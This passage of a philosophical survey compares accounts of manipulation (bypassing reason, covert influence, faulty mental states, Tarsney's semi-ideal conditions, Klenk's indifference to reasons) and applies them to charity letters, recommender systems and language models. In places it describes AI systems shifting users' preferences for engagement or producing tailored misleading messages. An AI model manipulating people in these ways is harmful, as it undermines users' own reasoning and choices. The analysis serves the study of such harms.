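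Imitation is a more serious problem for the incentive test. Novels and web pages often contain manipulation, and a language model that learns to predict such text may learn to write a guilt trip without being rewarded for a reader's reaction. A defender of the optimization account could trace the guilt trip back to people who used those phrases because they worked. A defender of the incentive test can't give this reply if the test considers only the model's own score. This is one reason the paper recommends examining the whole training setup, including the data.

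### Natural compared with what?

All of these methods need a baseline, an account of how the person would have turned out without the system's influence. The choice of baseline doesn't matter in the news example, because any later taste the designers assume adds the same number of later clicks to both totals, and the calm article stays 0.1 ahead. The choice matters much more if designers penalize a system for moving people away from the baseline, because the baseline then determines what counts as moving them.

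Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, would ideally define natural change as what would happen to the preferences of a user who could take in all the available content and had full control over how her preferences developed. Since no such user exists, they used people's preferences after contact with a random recommender. They then trained a recommender on simulated users and scored its recommendations separately by the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and their natural preferences.

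A recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, while the one trained on the combined score got 5.28. Judged by users' natural preferences, however, the engagement-only recommender scored −1.09 and the other 4.57. The researchers had designed the simulation so that shifting users' preferences would increase engagement, and they had trained the second recommender on the same measures they used to judge it. The result is therefore weak evidence about real users, though it suggests that the method can work if the model of users is good, with about 30 percent less engagement in this case. The combined score also still counts engagement from users whose preferences have changed, so it weakens the incentive to change them but doesn't remove it.

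A random recommender is only one way to represent the absence of a recommender. *Characterizing Manipulation* also mentions listing posts by date, using a competitor's recommender, and having no platform. Some users might become more polarized without a recommender's influence, and a program that kept them close to that natural path would then be helping to polarize them.

Max Harms's 2024 proposal to penalize an AI for changing people's values used a different baseline, the values people would have had if the AI had done nothing. Harms offered this only as a stopgap and admitted it would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. It could also discourage the AI from protecting people. If a woman would join a cult unless her AI helped her see through its recruiters, the baseline is her values as a cult member, so helping her counts as changing her values. Designers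 could reduce this problem by using as the baseline the values she would have if the AI went silent for only a minute, which are roughly her current values.

Byrnes objects in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that even plain true facts can change what a person wants. He considers comparing her instead with an idealized copy of herself who has unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. An AI would be counseling her if it moved her toward the copy's conclusions and manipulating her if it moved her away from them. This baseline handles the history of philosophy. But nobody can observe the copy, and Byrnes doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it. Designers would also have to define good reflection, and the optimization account was attractive partly because it didn't need a theory of good reasoning.

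In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) proposed limiting how far a system may move people's preferences from what they would be under a reference policy, and said that the right reference depends on the context. They doubt that people have fixed preferences for a system to leave alone. Even a survey question can shape the preference it is meant to measure, so asking people about their natural tastes may already change them. Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Designers could use these layers to protect a person's values while letting a system change that person's plans, much as Harms suggested. But the layers affect one another, so enough changes to someone's plans may also change their values.

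### Which changes to protect against

If designers mark all of a person's beliefs as delicate, they rule out teaching. For example, a program might choose the order of math exercises and be scored on students' later results. If the designers calculate that score as though each student's beliefs were what they would have been without the lessons, a good explanation adds nothing to it. *Characterizing Manipulation* uses such a tutor to argue against counting all intentional influence as manipulation, since the tutor would be useless if it didn't try to change what students believe.

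The diagram doesn't distinguish the tutor from the outrage site, because in both cases a path runs from the action through the person's mind to the score. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues made the same point with an example in which a program can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. He would hate this at first, but afterward he would want the program to keep showing him conspiracies. They noted that the influence can look desirable in a different story with exactly the same mathematics, such as one where the program gets him through the dull early stages of learning the piano.

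Their own proposal allows a program to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences that person might come to have. A tutor could pass this test if students were glad of the lessons both before and after taking them. The conspiracy program fails it, but so would the piano program if the numbers were the same. In many of their examples, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Each of the seven other objectives they compared could leave some people worse off, by their own standards, than if the system had never existed.

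These difficulties are greater for written persuasion than for recommendations. A news site can compete for a reader's next click while leaving her long-term taste alone, but a charity's letter can hardly raise money except by changing what its readers believe, feel or want. If the charity treated every part of a reader's mind as delicate, it would have little left to optimize except perhaps how easy the donation form is to fill in. To allow a clear account of what a donation pays for but rule out a heavy-handed appeal to guilt, it would have to treat guilt as delicate and understanding as open to influence, and the diagram gives no basis for that distinction.

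## Accounts based on what happens to the listener's reasoning

Most philosophers who define manipulation explain what is wrong with it by what happens to the listener's reasoning. If a charity's letter explains what a donation pays for, the reader can weigh that as a reason to give. If the letter plays on her guilt instead, these philosophers think her reasoning may go wrong. They disagree about how it goes wrong, partly because they start from different examples.

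### Going around reason

On the simplest account, called the bypassing account, manipulation is influence that goes around a person's reasoning. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) repeats a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner that fits this account. Skinner's students supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, and he was soon lecturing from the hallway. They gave him no reason to move, good or bad, but rewarded him until he wanted to. Subliminal advertising would be another clear example if, as people imagine, a message too brief to notice could make someone buy a drink.

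Most everyday manipulation isn't like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if bypassing means that reasoning plays no part, none of the ten tactics Irving might use on Tonya counts as manipulation. Tonya knows that Irving is nagging her, and she can think about whether to give in. Some manipulators depend on their targets' reasoning. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture in his speeches to attract religious conservatives. The tactic works only if they infer that he is like them and take this as a reason to vote for him.

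On a looser version of the account, manipulation is any influence that works by non-rational means. This covers guilt trips, but also graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, shown to smokers who already know the risks. It may even cover an appeal to the Golden Rule, which asks people to imagine how they would feel if someone did to them what they are about to do. Few people would call the pictures or the appeal manipulative.

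A defender could reply that emotions can be part of good reasoning, and that a smoker who feels afraid is responding sensibly to a real danger. That seems right, but the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to distinguish manipulative emotional appeals from other ones, and the defender now needs another way to do that.

### Hidden influence

Perhaps a manipulator only has to get around the target's awareness. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Lying can influence someone covertly. Susser and colleagues think putting the salads at eye level in a cafeteria is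 plausibly manipulative too, though perhaps justified. They don't object to nutrition labels, which people can read and think about.

Their account explains why people who discover they were manipulated often feel like puppets. It also fits online advertising, where a person can see an ad without seeing why it reached her. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal documents in which Facebook described working out when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this information to target ads. If an advertiser did use it, a teenager would know she was looking at an ad for clothes, but not that it had appeared because she felt insecure.

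Open manipulation is harder for the account to explain. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, collects several examples. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice can clearly see what he is doing. In an example from Gorin, a recovering alcoholic is competing with a colleague for a promotion. The colleague drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, without hiding the aim. Eventually she relapses and loses the promotion.

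Susser and colleagues suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one. They also argue that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account when deciding what to do. This is probably true of many sales tricks, but the recovering alcoholic drinks even though she knows what her rival is trying to do.

Klenk's further objection seems weaker. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer notices. Klenk argues that if manipulation has to stay hidden, the salesman's act stops being manipulation once the buyer notices it. But Susser and colleagues can say that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed, just as a liar whom nobody believes has tried to deceive and failed. They can't say this about a teenager who nags for a phone, because he isn't trying to hide anything.

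### Falling short of one's reasons

Gorin's hardest case for accounts that define manipulation as damaging the listener's reasoning involves two cousins, Jacques and James. Jacques believes in God and thinks that without God, life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. James, who will inherit money when Jacques dies, finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. After reflecting on them, Jacques accepts them and kills himself. James told no lies and exploited no bias, and Jacques reasoned correctly from what he believed. Gorin concludes that a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons and sound arguments.

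Gorin's own 2018 account defines manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups it with Massimo Renzo's more detailed account. In Renzo's 2025 version, a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, aiming to make her fall short either by not doing what she has reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason. The second possibility matters because people sometimes manipulate someone for that person's own good. If a doctor gets a patient to take a drug she needs by making her afraid of disappointing him, the patient does the right thing, but not because the drug will help her.

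Renzo thinks manipulators rely on their targets' reasoning, rather than switching it off, and turn it to their own purposes, as the candidate does with his biblical quotations. His account therefore handles ordinary manipulation much better than the bypassing account does.

"Reasons" can mean several things. Jacques responded properly to his reasons as he saw them, so James made him fall short only if he had other reasons that didn't depend on his beliefs about God. A donor may have a moral reason to give and a prudential reason to keep the money for her rent. A letter that gets her to donate helps her respond to the first but leads her to neglect the second. Until defenders of the account say which reasons count, and what to do when they conflict, it is hard to know how the account applies to many appeals for money.

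### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulation as trying to move someone away from certain ideals for her beliefs, desires and emotions. Noggle compares these three to levers that a manipulator can adjust, and he gives each its own ideals instead of judging a person's reasoning as a whole. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that bear on their situation. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and make important things stand out.

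Noggle's account covers a wide range of tactics. Some charities collect for a good cause without mentioning that most of the money goes on overhead, including large salaries, which keeps a relevant fact out of donors' minds. In the Bible, Satan reminds Christ of his hunger while he is fasting, to make a desire stronger than Christ's judgment that he should go on fasting. This involves no deception. Noggle also explains sulking. Suppose Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks to make his preference count for more than it should, since Gretel already knows what he wants.

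The account also explains when the smoking pictures are manipulative. In Noggle's view, describing starving children in vivid detail isn't manipulative if the speaker is trying to get the listener to give the children's suffering the weight it deserves. Likewise, a frightening picture of a diseased lung is acceptable if it is used to get people to give the risk of smoking the weight it deserves, but manipulative if it is used to make a trivial risk seem deadly.

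People disagree about how much fear or guilt a situation deserves, so the definition has to specify whose standard applies. Noggle chooses the influencer's. This keeps manipulation parallel to lying, since a person who says what she believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. It also means people can tell whether they are manipulating someone, which they need to know to follow a rule against it.

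The drawback of this standard is that sincere people can't manipulate. A racist who stirs up racial fears that he considers justified isn't manipulating anyone, though Noggle adds that what he is doing may be worse. Mike, who thinks that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty about worrying her parents, isn't manipulating anyone either. This is awkward because Barnhill offers his behavior as a plain example of manipulation. An objective standard would count both men as manipulators, but then people could manipulate by honest mistake, and somebody would have to work out how guilty Janice really ought to feel.

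Barnhill's own 2014 definition adds that the person's beliefs, desires or emotions must fall short in a way that is typically, or in the circumstances probably, not in her self-interest. This fits fraud and the colleague's relapse, but it fits less well when someone manipulates a friend into seeing a doctor. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives a counterexample to the whole approach. A politician who doesn't care about the environment notices that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins. The voters accept good arguments for a true conclusion, so it is hard to find an ideal that the politician wants them to violate. She may want them to believe, falsely, that she cares, but the tactic could work just as well on voters who never think about her motives.

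### Pressure, mistakes and machines

Some manipulation works by making it unpleasant to refuse. This social pressure is unrelated to optimization pressure. In Klenk's example, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. Carola need not have any false beliefs, and if Mark means it, her alarm is appropriate too, so there may be nothing faulty in her state of mind.

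Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation uses it. They still need to say which pressure is manipulative, since a union that threatens to strike pressures an employer, and people don't normally call that manipulation. In 1978, in one of the earliest philosophical papers on manipulation, Joel Rudinow proposed that a manipulator either deceives the target or plays on a supposed weakness of the target. This excludes most strikes. It includes Mark, who plays on Carola's concern for him, if concern for one's husband counts as a weakness.

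An account that defines manipulation as trickery or pressure doesn't explain why both count as manipulation. Noggle tried to explain this in a 2025 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Noggle also wrote, he now holds that all manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes. Trickery gives them faulty beliefs, desires or emotions. Pressure gets them to act against their own better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia. For example, parents who think their son is too young for a phone, but buy him one to end the nagging, are acting against their better judgment.

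This works well for people who give in and know that they shouldn't have. But giving in can also be sensible. Carola may correctly judge that eating a bad lunch is better than letting her husband hurt himself. In that case she has made no mistake, though Mark has surely manipulated her.

Shlomo Cohen thinks the search for a single definition of manipulation has failed. In *Manipulation*, a chapter of *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) treats it as a cluster concept, meaning that several features count toward calling something manipulation but none is necessary. The encyclopedia entry lists these features: the manipulator intends to work on the target as if she were a machine, gets into her head, exploits her psychological vulnerabilities and isn't open about it, and the influence has effects she doesn't want and differs from what people would expect in the situation. An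 act with more of these features, or stronger ones, is a clearer case, and there is no sharp line where manipulation begins.

The metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism holds the cluster together. Skinner's students fit it perfectly. A charity that predicts how much money each of 100 drafts will bring in fits it fairly well, since it treats its readers as something that takes in text and gives out donations. In this respect Cohen comes closer than the others to the optimization account, but Cohen doesn't conclude that the charity is doing anything wrong. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, another chapter of the book, Cohen (2025) rejects the view that manipulation always shows disrespect for people.

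A cluster concept can accommodate nearly all the examples so far, including open guilt trips and harmful but honest arguments. It helps less with disputed cases that have some features but not others. If the charity's best letter is accurate and its readers are glad they gave, Cohen's list has considerations on both sides, and people who weigh them differently may reach different verdicts.

### What a person would endorse with more information and time

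Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, wanted a stricter standard for AI-generated statements than the ones people apply to each other. People tolerate an advertisement that mentions a car's safety award but omits the better award a competitor won, because they expect such omissions and one person can do only so much damage with them. AI systems, however, can produce misleading but true messages in enormous quantities and tailor each one to its reader.

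Tarsney defines manipulation by its effects, since people disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions. On this account, a statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person's behavior further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to do the same to her beliefs about that question.

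A person is in semi-ideal conditions if someone has presented her with all the relevant information available to humanity, such as what is on the public internet, and she has had enough time to think, given the question's difficulty. The conditions are only semi-ideal because she may still lack facts that nobody has published, misunderstand what she reads, or reason badly.

Tarsney sets the bar this low on purpose. Researchers could put real people in something close to these conditions and see what they conclude, without first deciding which conclusion is rational. The low bar also keeps developers from using the definition to justify misleading people for their own good. Even if vaccines are generally safe, an AI that hid evidence about side effects to convince people of this could defend itself only by showing that people who had seen the evidence would endorse the belief themselves.

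Suppose a woman thinks it 50 percent likely that a charity spends its money well, and would settle on 70 percent after studying everything available. A leaflet that raises her estimate to 80 percent isn't deceptive, because it leaves her 10 points from 70 instead of 20. A leaflet that raises it to 95 percent or lowers it to 40 percent is deceptive, because it leaves her farther from 70 than she started. Whether the leaflet is literally true makes no difference in any of these cases.

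For a choice, Tarsney compares what the person does after hearing the statement with what she would have done without it. The gambler who was shown only the blue arm's record would otherwise have kept pulling blue. If records of both arms were available and she had time to study them, she would endorse pulling blue, so the report that made her switch to red was manipulative. The report deceived her about which arm pays more, but not about the blue arm's average, since her estimate of that average moved toward the truth. These judgments hold whether or not the adviser earned a commission.

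Under this definition, only the outcome matters, not how a statement worked. Tarsney regards this as an advantage. An AI so reliable that people follow its advice without thinking may bypass their deliberation, but that is no cause for complaint if it leads them where they would want to go. Influence also doesn't have to be hidden to count as manipulation, since people usually know that advertisements are trying to sway them. But under this definition, an invented story about a sick child wouldn't be manipulative if it got someone to support a charity she would have chosen anyway after careful research, while an honest misprint that sent her to the wrong charity would be. These would be serious problems for an analysis of the ordinary word, but they matter less for a safety standard, which is meant to prevent people from ending up with beliefs and choices they would reject.

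Applying the standard is harder. Tarsney estimates that directly checking even one AI model would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and proposes training other AI systems to spot misleading statements and supply the missing context. The comparison also requires somebody to decide which information is relevant and how to present it, and wording alone can change a choice, as with the surgeon's survival and fatality rates. The conclusions people reach in semi-ideal conditions may therefore depend partly on who set up those conditions.

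### Comparison with the optimization account

The table applies three of these accounts and the optimization account to five cases. "Faulty states" means Noggle's 1996 version, in which the influencer's own standard determines whether a state is faulty.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty states | Semi-ideal conditions | Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best of 100 letters, with a made-up deadline | Yes | Yes | Only if the reader would not endorse giving | Yes |
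| The best of 100 letters, plain and accurate | No | No | Only if the reader would not endorse giving | Yes, to some degree |
| An adviser on commission shows only the blue record | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes, because he chose it for its effect |
| An adviser with no other record shows the same one | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mike's guilt trip, in the first words that occur to him | No | No, since he thinks guilt is warranted | Only if Janice would not endorse canceling | Hardly |

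The accounts mostly agree that the made-up deadline is manipulative, although for different reasons. It gives readers a false belief that they can't easily detect, and the charity chose it because it brought in money. In many of the most familiar examples of manipulation, such as scams and propaganda, someone has likewise tried hard to find what works, and what they found is bad for people's reasoning.

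These accounts differ most sharply from the optimization definition on the plain and accurate letter. Nothing is wrong with the reader's reasoning, so by these accounts the letter is not manipulative. Tarsney even proposes optimizing for people's responses. The AI systems that supply missing context could be rewarded for statements whose effects on people's beliefs match what people conclude after long inquiry. This has the same form as Meta's method of training a model on clicks. If manipulation depends only on how strongly a message was selected for its effect, these systems would be highly manipulative, even though they would move people toward conclusions those people would endorse.

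A defender of the optimization account could make an exception for systems that aim at well-informed belief. But she would then have to explain what makes a belief well informed, and that explanation would come from Tarsney or Noggle.

In other cases the optimization account gives the more natural verdict. It counts James as manipulative because he chose his arguments for their effect on his cousin. Breakey (2023) describes a gentler case in which Anna gives Bob only accurate and relevant reasons for something she believes, but leaves out facts she thinks would mislead him. Noggle's 1996 account would probably treat this as honest counsel, because she is trying to lead Bob to the truth as she sees it. Breakey argues that she is manipulating him by rational means. The optimization account supports Breakey's view, because she left out those facts to keep Bob from drawing the wrong conclusion.

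Computer programs are another such case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests different content and notifications and keeps whatever gets more people to buy a product or vote for a candidate. It might settle on tactics that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. Yet Susser and colleagues, Renzo, and Noggle (1996) all require an intention, which the algorithm may not have.

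Neither kind of theory can be reduced to the other, because the facts each depends on can vary independently. Suppose a charity sends a reader a frightening letter with a donation deadline, and she donates in a panic. Her reasoning could be the same whether the charity wrote one draft or 100. Now suppose the charity picked the letter from 100 drafts and mailed it to three people. One panics, another looks up the deadline and finds that it is false, and the third had already decided to give and barely reads it. The charity selected the letter the same way for all three, but they reasoned differently.

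A theory based on the listener's reasoning can still disagree with the optimization definition even if it also considers the sender's intentions. A charity might search hard for the letter that makes readers feel guiltiest while sincerely believing that they ought to feel that guilty. By Noggle's 1996 standard, it isn't manipulating them, however many drafts it tried. The two kinds of theory might still agree often in practice, if choosing letters for the money they raise tends to favor ones that frighten or mislead. In that case, knowing that a charity had optimized its letter would be a reason to suspect that the letter interferes with people's reasoning, but someone would still have to check whether it does.

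## Accounts based on the speaker's indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has developed an account of manipulation close to the optimization account. Under both, whether a message is manipulative depends on how the sender chose it, not on what happened in the listener's mind. If a charity mails whichever of 100 letters raises the most money, both accounts count the letter as manipulative. The optimization account does so because the charity selected the letter for readers' response, while Klenk's does so because the charity didn't choose it in order to show readers why they should give.

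### What guides the choice

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation as purposeful influence where the aim of revealing reasons to the target doesn't explain the influencer's choice of means.

The first condition rules out accidental influence. Someone who shouts "Hold the door!" wants the door held, but a very tall man who intimidates people just by his height isn't trying to influence them. The second condition compares the influencer with someone who tries to show others what reasons they have to do, believe, want or feel something. This doesn't require an argument. For example, a passenger who yells when a car is about to hit something gives the driver a reason to brake.

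In an earlier version, Klenk described a typical manipulator as someone who would have chosen the same method even if it hadn't revealed the target's reasons. It doesn't matter whether the manipulator thinks those reasons exist. Parents who are sure their small child has good reasons to go to bed may still use whatever gets her there fastest. This counts as manipulation, though Klenk suspects it is often permissible.

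Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. A liar wants people to believe something false, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Shakespeare's Iago plots with great care to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful, but cares about Othello's reasons only because they will make Othello do what Iago wants. Klenk used to call this attitude "carelessness" and switched to "indifference" because the old word made manipulators sound lazy.

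### Function instead of intention

Klenk's 2021 definition still required someone who aims to influence the target. His later work replaces the aim with a function, meaning roughly what a thing is there to do. One of his examples is a subscription that is hard to cancel. The design's function is to lock customers in, which explains why the company uses it even if no employee ever intended to trap anyone. Another is YouTube's "watch next" feature, whose function is to keep people watching. It may suggest an extremist video because people tend to keep watching it, and whether they have any reason to watch it doesn't affect the choice.

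Dropping the requirement of an intention to trick someone matters most when nobody checks what an optimization process selected. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk 2024) discusses software that automatically installs whichever version of a web page sells most. The site's owner may not know that the winning page misleads people. Accounts that require an intention to trick don't count this as manipulation, but Klenk's does, because the owner let sales alone determine the design.

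Klenk thinks these accounts misdescribe ordinary fraud too. A swindler who texts a parent while pretending to be her child in trouble wants the money, and would use an honest method if it worked better. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that getting people to violate norms of belief or emotion is a side effect of manipulation, not its aim. This claim seems too strong for the swindler, who intends the parent to believe something false, even if only as a means.

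A definition of manipulation that doesn't require intention needs another way to exclude accidental influence. Jessica Pepp and three other philosophers worked on this problem in a 2022 chapter, *Manipulative Machines*. A short companion piece from Cardiff University, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, describes a man named Daniel who suddenly wants to get drunk and relive the excitement of a past relationship after another person unwittingly triggers the desire. The desire bypasses his rational decision-making, but nobody has manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues want a definition that excludes Daniel's case but still covers Instagram's algorithm, without requiring the algorithm to have intentions.

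Klenk's first condition does this, because the other person's effect on Daniel doesn't explain why that person was there or behaved that way, whereas a feed's effect on its users does explain what it shows them. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), also by Klenk, treats the statement that a recommender "wants" people to stay as a metaphor, and supports it by pointing to what the system optimizes for. So for machines, Klenk identifies the purpose of an influence much as the optimization account does.

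His account therefore has the same trouble with the lullaby that families kept singing because it put babies to sleep. The song has a function, and nobody kept it to reveal reasons to babies, so it meets both conditions.

### A politician with good arguments

Gorin gives the case that best separates these accounts from the bypassing account, on which manipulation goes around a person's reasoning. Candidate Green is running for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she would lose if she campaigned mainly on that, so she asks polling experts which issues voters care about most. She adopts the most popular position on everything except emissions, argues for these positions persuasively, and wins. Then she aggressively pursues climate policies that most of her supporters oppose.

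Gorin adds that the popular policies are the right ones. The people who voted for Green because of those policies therefore had good reason to vote for her, and acted for that reason. Gorin still thinks Green manipulated them, because she chose her policies only by whether they would get her elected.

On the bypassing account, she didn't manipulate the voters, since her arguments engaged their reasoning throughout. On the indifference account she did, because she chose the arguments for the votes they would bring. She also did on the optimization account, but the degree depends on how much she searched for a message that would win votes. Her pollsters compared many possible platforms, so she manipulated the voters quite a lot. If she had only guessed what they wanted to hear, she would have manipulated them much less on this account, while Klenk's verdict would be the same.

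A skeptic could say that the case seems manipulative only because Green has a hidden agenda, but Klenk's version has no such agenda. In it, a trickster discovers that voters are rational and fully informed, so he switches to good arguments. Klenk thinks he is still manipulating them, because he cares only about what works. This is less obviously manipulation than Green's case, and someone who doesn't share Klenk's intuition may see only an ambitious politician making good arguments.

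The trickster is also a problem for Klenk's earlier description of a manipulator, which tests whether he would have used the same arguments if they hadn't revealed any reasons. He wouldn't have, because rational voters would have ignored them, so by that test he isn't manipulating anyone. A better test is whether he would have used a worthless argument if it had won just as many votes. He would have, which shows that he is indifferent to reasons.

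None of this settles whether the voters were manipulated. Klenk treats that as a separate question, and in 2022 proposed that a person's behavior is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If a bad dream had made Othello suspect his wife, his jealousy would be tragic, but nobody would have manipulated him. If Iago's scheming had led Othello to a suspicion that happened to be true, Othello could still complain about how he came to hold it.

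### Hard searches and lazy choices

Klenk says that manipulation depends on whether revealing reasons plays a decisive role in the choice of means, not on how carefully the manipulator selects them. The table shows how this differs from judging a letter by optimization pressure.

| How a charity chose its letter | Indifference account | Optimization account, judged by amount |
|---|---|---|
| The best of 100 at showing readers what a donation pays for | Not manipulative | Strongly manipulative |
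| The best of 100 at raising money | Manipulative | Strongly manipulative |
| The first draft, written to show what a donation pays for | Not manipulative | Hardly manipulative |
| The first sad photograph to hand, used because sad photographs bring in money | Manipulative | Hardly manipulative |

The two accounts disagree completely about the first and last letters. A defender of the optimization account could agree with Klenk about the first letter by adopting the target version, in which the response the sender wanted matters, and exempting understanding as a target. To agree about the last letter, she would also have to stop measuring manipulation by the amount of searching.

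A message can reveal a reason without getting the response its sender wants. A charity's letter can make clear what a donation would pay for and still leave the reader unwilling to give, perhaps because she needs the money for rent. A charity that wanted only to reveal reasons would count that letter as a success, while one that wanted to persuade would try another draft.

Klenk also treats an act as either manipulative or not, with only its wrongness coming in degrees. This makes it harder for him to explain why some advertisements seem more manipulative than others, unless people mean only that some are worse.

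The philosopher Marcia Baron does allow for degrees of manipulativeness. In *Manipulativeness* (2003), she treats it as a vice of excess in trying to influence others. The corresponding vice of deficiency would be holding back too much, as when a host says nothing while a drunk guest gets into his car. Someone who avoids both vices tries to influence people when it is appropriate and by acceptable means. People can be more or less manipulative depending on how far they go beyond that.

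Baron's view differs from the optimization account, though the two sound similar, because trying too hard to influence people is different from searching hard for the right words. A man who has to steer every decision his friends make may be very manipulative in Baron's sense, even if he says the first thing that occurs to him. A charity that tests 100 drafts and then sends one courteous letter a year has optimized much more, though few people would say it interferes too much in their lives. Applying Baron's view also requires judging how much influence is appropriate, while counting drafts does not.

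### Which reasons, and for whom?

Klenk acknowledges that "revealing reasons" needs a fuller account, and part of it comes from an exchange about companies that explain their algorithms to the public. Klenk had argued that such an explanation is manipulative if a company designs it to win trust without regard to whether it reveals reasons for trusting the system. Another philosopher, Franke, objected in 2024 that preventing this kind of manipulation means helping people live as their "higher selves" would, which is risky because officials can easily be wrong about what those selves want, or can claim special insight into it for their own ends.

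Klenk (2024), in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*, replied that the account concerns how people influence each other and doesn't prescribe what anyone should end up believing or wanting. The account also leaves open whether a manipulative explanation is permissible, so banning one requires a further argument. This answers the charge of authoritarianism fairly well.

In the same reply, Klenk links revealing reasons to giving people information they can use. A company might accurately tell a customer that an algorithm's output determines her credit rating, but if she doesn't know what a credit rating is or how it affects her life, this gives her no reason to do anything. Someone who wants to reveal reasons to a particular person therefore has to predict how she will understand the message. That prediction could count as a sign of manipulation under the counterfactual version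 of the optimization account, which tests whether a message depended on the reaction the sender expected.

Klenk, like Renzo, still has to say which reasons count when they conflict. Breakey's example of Anna raises a related difficulty. Anna leaves out a true fact because she thinks it would mislead Bob, who has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out. She is trying to reveal reasons to him if that means helping him see what the evidence really supports, but not if it means letting him see all the evidence he would consider relevant. Klenk's definition doesn't specify which meaning applies.

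Mixed motives cause a further problem. Suppose a charity writes 100 drafts that sincerely try to explain its work, and mails the one that raises the most money. It made every draft informative because it wanted to reveal reasons, but it picked this one because it wanted money. If revealing reasons must play a decisive role, the verdict depends on whether we look at how the charity wrote the drafts or how it chose among them. Klenk has tentatively suggested a weaker requirement, that the aim of revealing reasons need not be the main motive but should be a cause of the choice and hold up across a range of circumstances. The charity might then pass if it would have rejected any draft that explained nothing, however much money that draft raised.

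### How much counts as manipulation

Klenk rejects the idea that manipulation is everything between rational persuasion and coercion, partly because it would count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation. But his own account seems to do the same, because the applicant would wear a suit whether or not it revealed any reason to hire him.

Klenk answers the general worry by saying that manipulation isn't always bad. He accepts that many sales would count as manipulative, because the seller isn't trying to reveal the buyer's reasons. He also allows that coercion may be manipulation with force added. His position is consistent, but defenders of the broader view could give the same answer about the suit. It also makes the label less informative, since people would learn little about whether to object to a message from hearing that it is manipulative.

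The problem is larger for language models. In 2021 Klenk doubted whether machines could aim to reveal reasons, since most couldn't understand what it is for one thing to be a reason for another. In 2024 he counted his account's fit with text generators, which he compared to Frankfurt's bullshitters, as an advantage. But he also warned that such systems might be manipulative by necessity, which would make it impossible to separate their legitimate uses from illegitimate ones.

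The idea of function could solve this problem. A road sign understands nothing, but its function can be to reveal a reason to slow down. Similarly, a language model's function depends on what its makers trained it or set it up to do. If a model only predicts text, it may reproduce a guilt trip without having the function of influencing the reader, so it fails Klenk's first condition and isn't manipulating anyone. Meta's ad-writing model, which the company trained on clicks, meets both conditions. A model that learned from people's ratings is harder to classify. Revealing reasons is part of its function if the raters rewarded answers for making the relevant considerations clear, but probably not if they rewarded whatever they enjoyed reading.

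So on this account, not all language model output is manipulative, but much of what commercial systems write may be. Applying the account also requires facts about training that users rarely have.

### Comparing a message with one meant to reveal reasons

Klenk suggests detecting indifference by working out what the system would have said to the same user in the same situation if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A difference between that message and the actual one could be a sign of manipulation. For example, the charity's winning letter might include a made-up deadline, which a letter meant to reveal reasons would have left out.

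The comparison fails on the cases that most distinguish Klenk's view. The trickster with rational voters uses the same arguments as an honest candidate would, so the comparison finds no difference. Likewise, the letter that raises the most money may also best explain the charity's work. By Klenk's definition, the charity still manipulates its readers if it considered only the money when choosing the letter.

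It can also raise false alarms. A sincere but clumsy writer may produce something far from the ideal explanation, and two good explanations of the same thing may share few words. Producing the ideal message also requires already knowing what revealing reasons involves.

In 2021, Klenk proposed a similar test that looks at the choice itself. He imagined asking whether the designers of Headspace, a meditation app, would have chosen its "Mindful Moments" notifications even if these hadn't revealed any reasons to be mindful. He wrote that "no" would show manipulation, but his definition requires "yes", since designers who were indifferent to revealing reasons would have chosen the notifications anyway.

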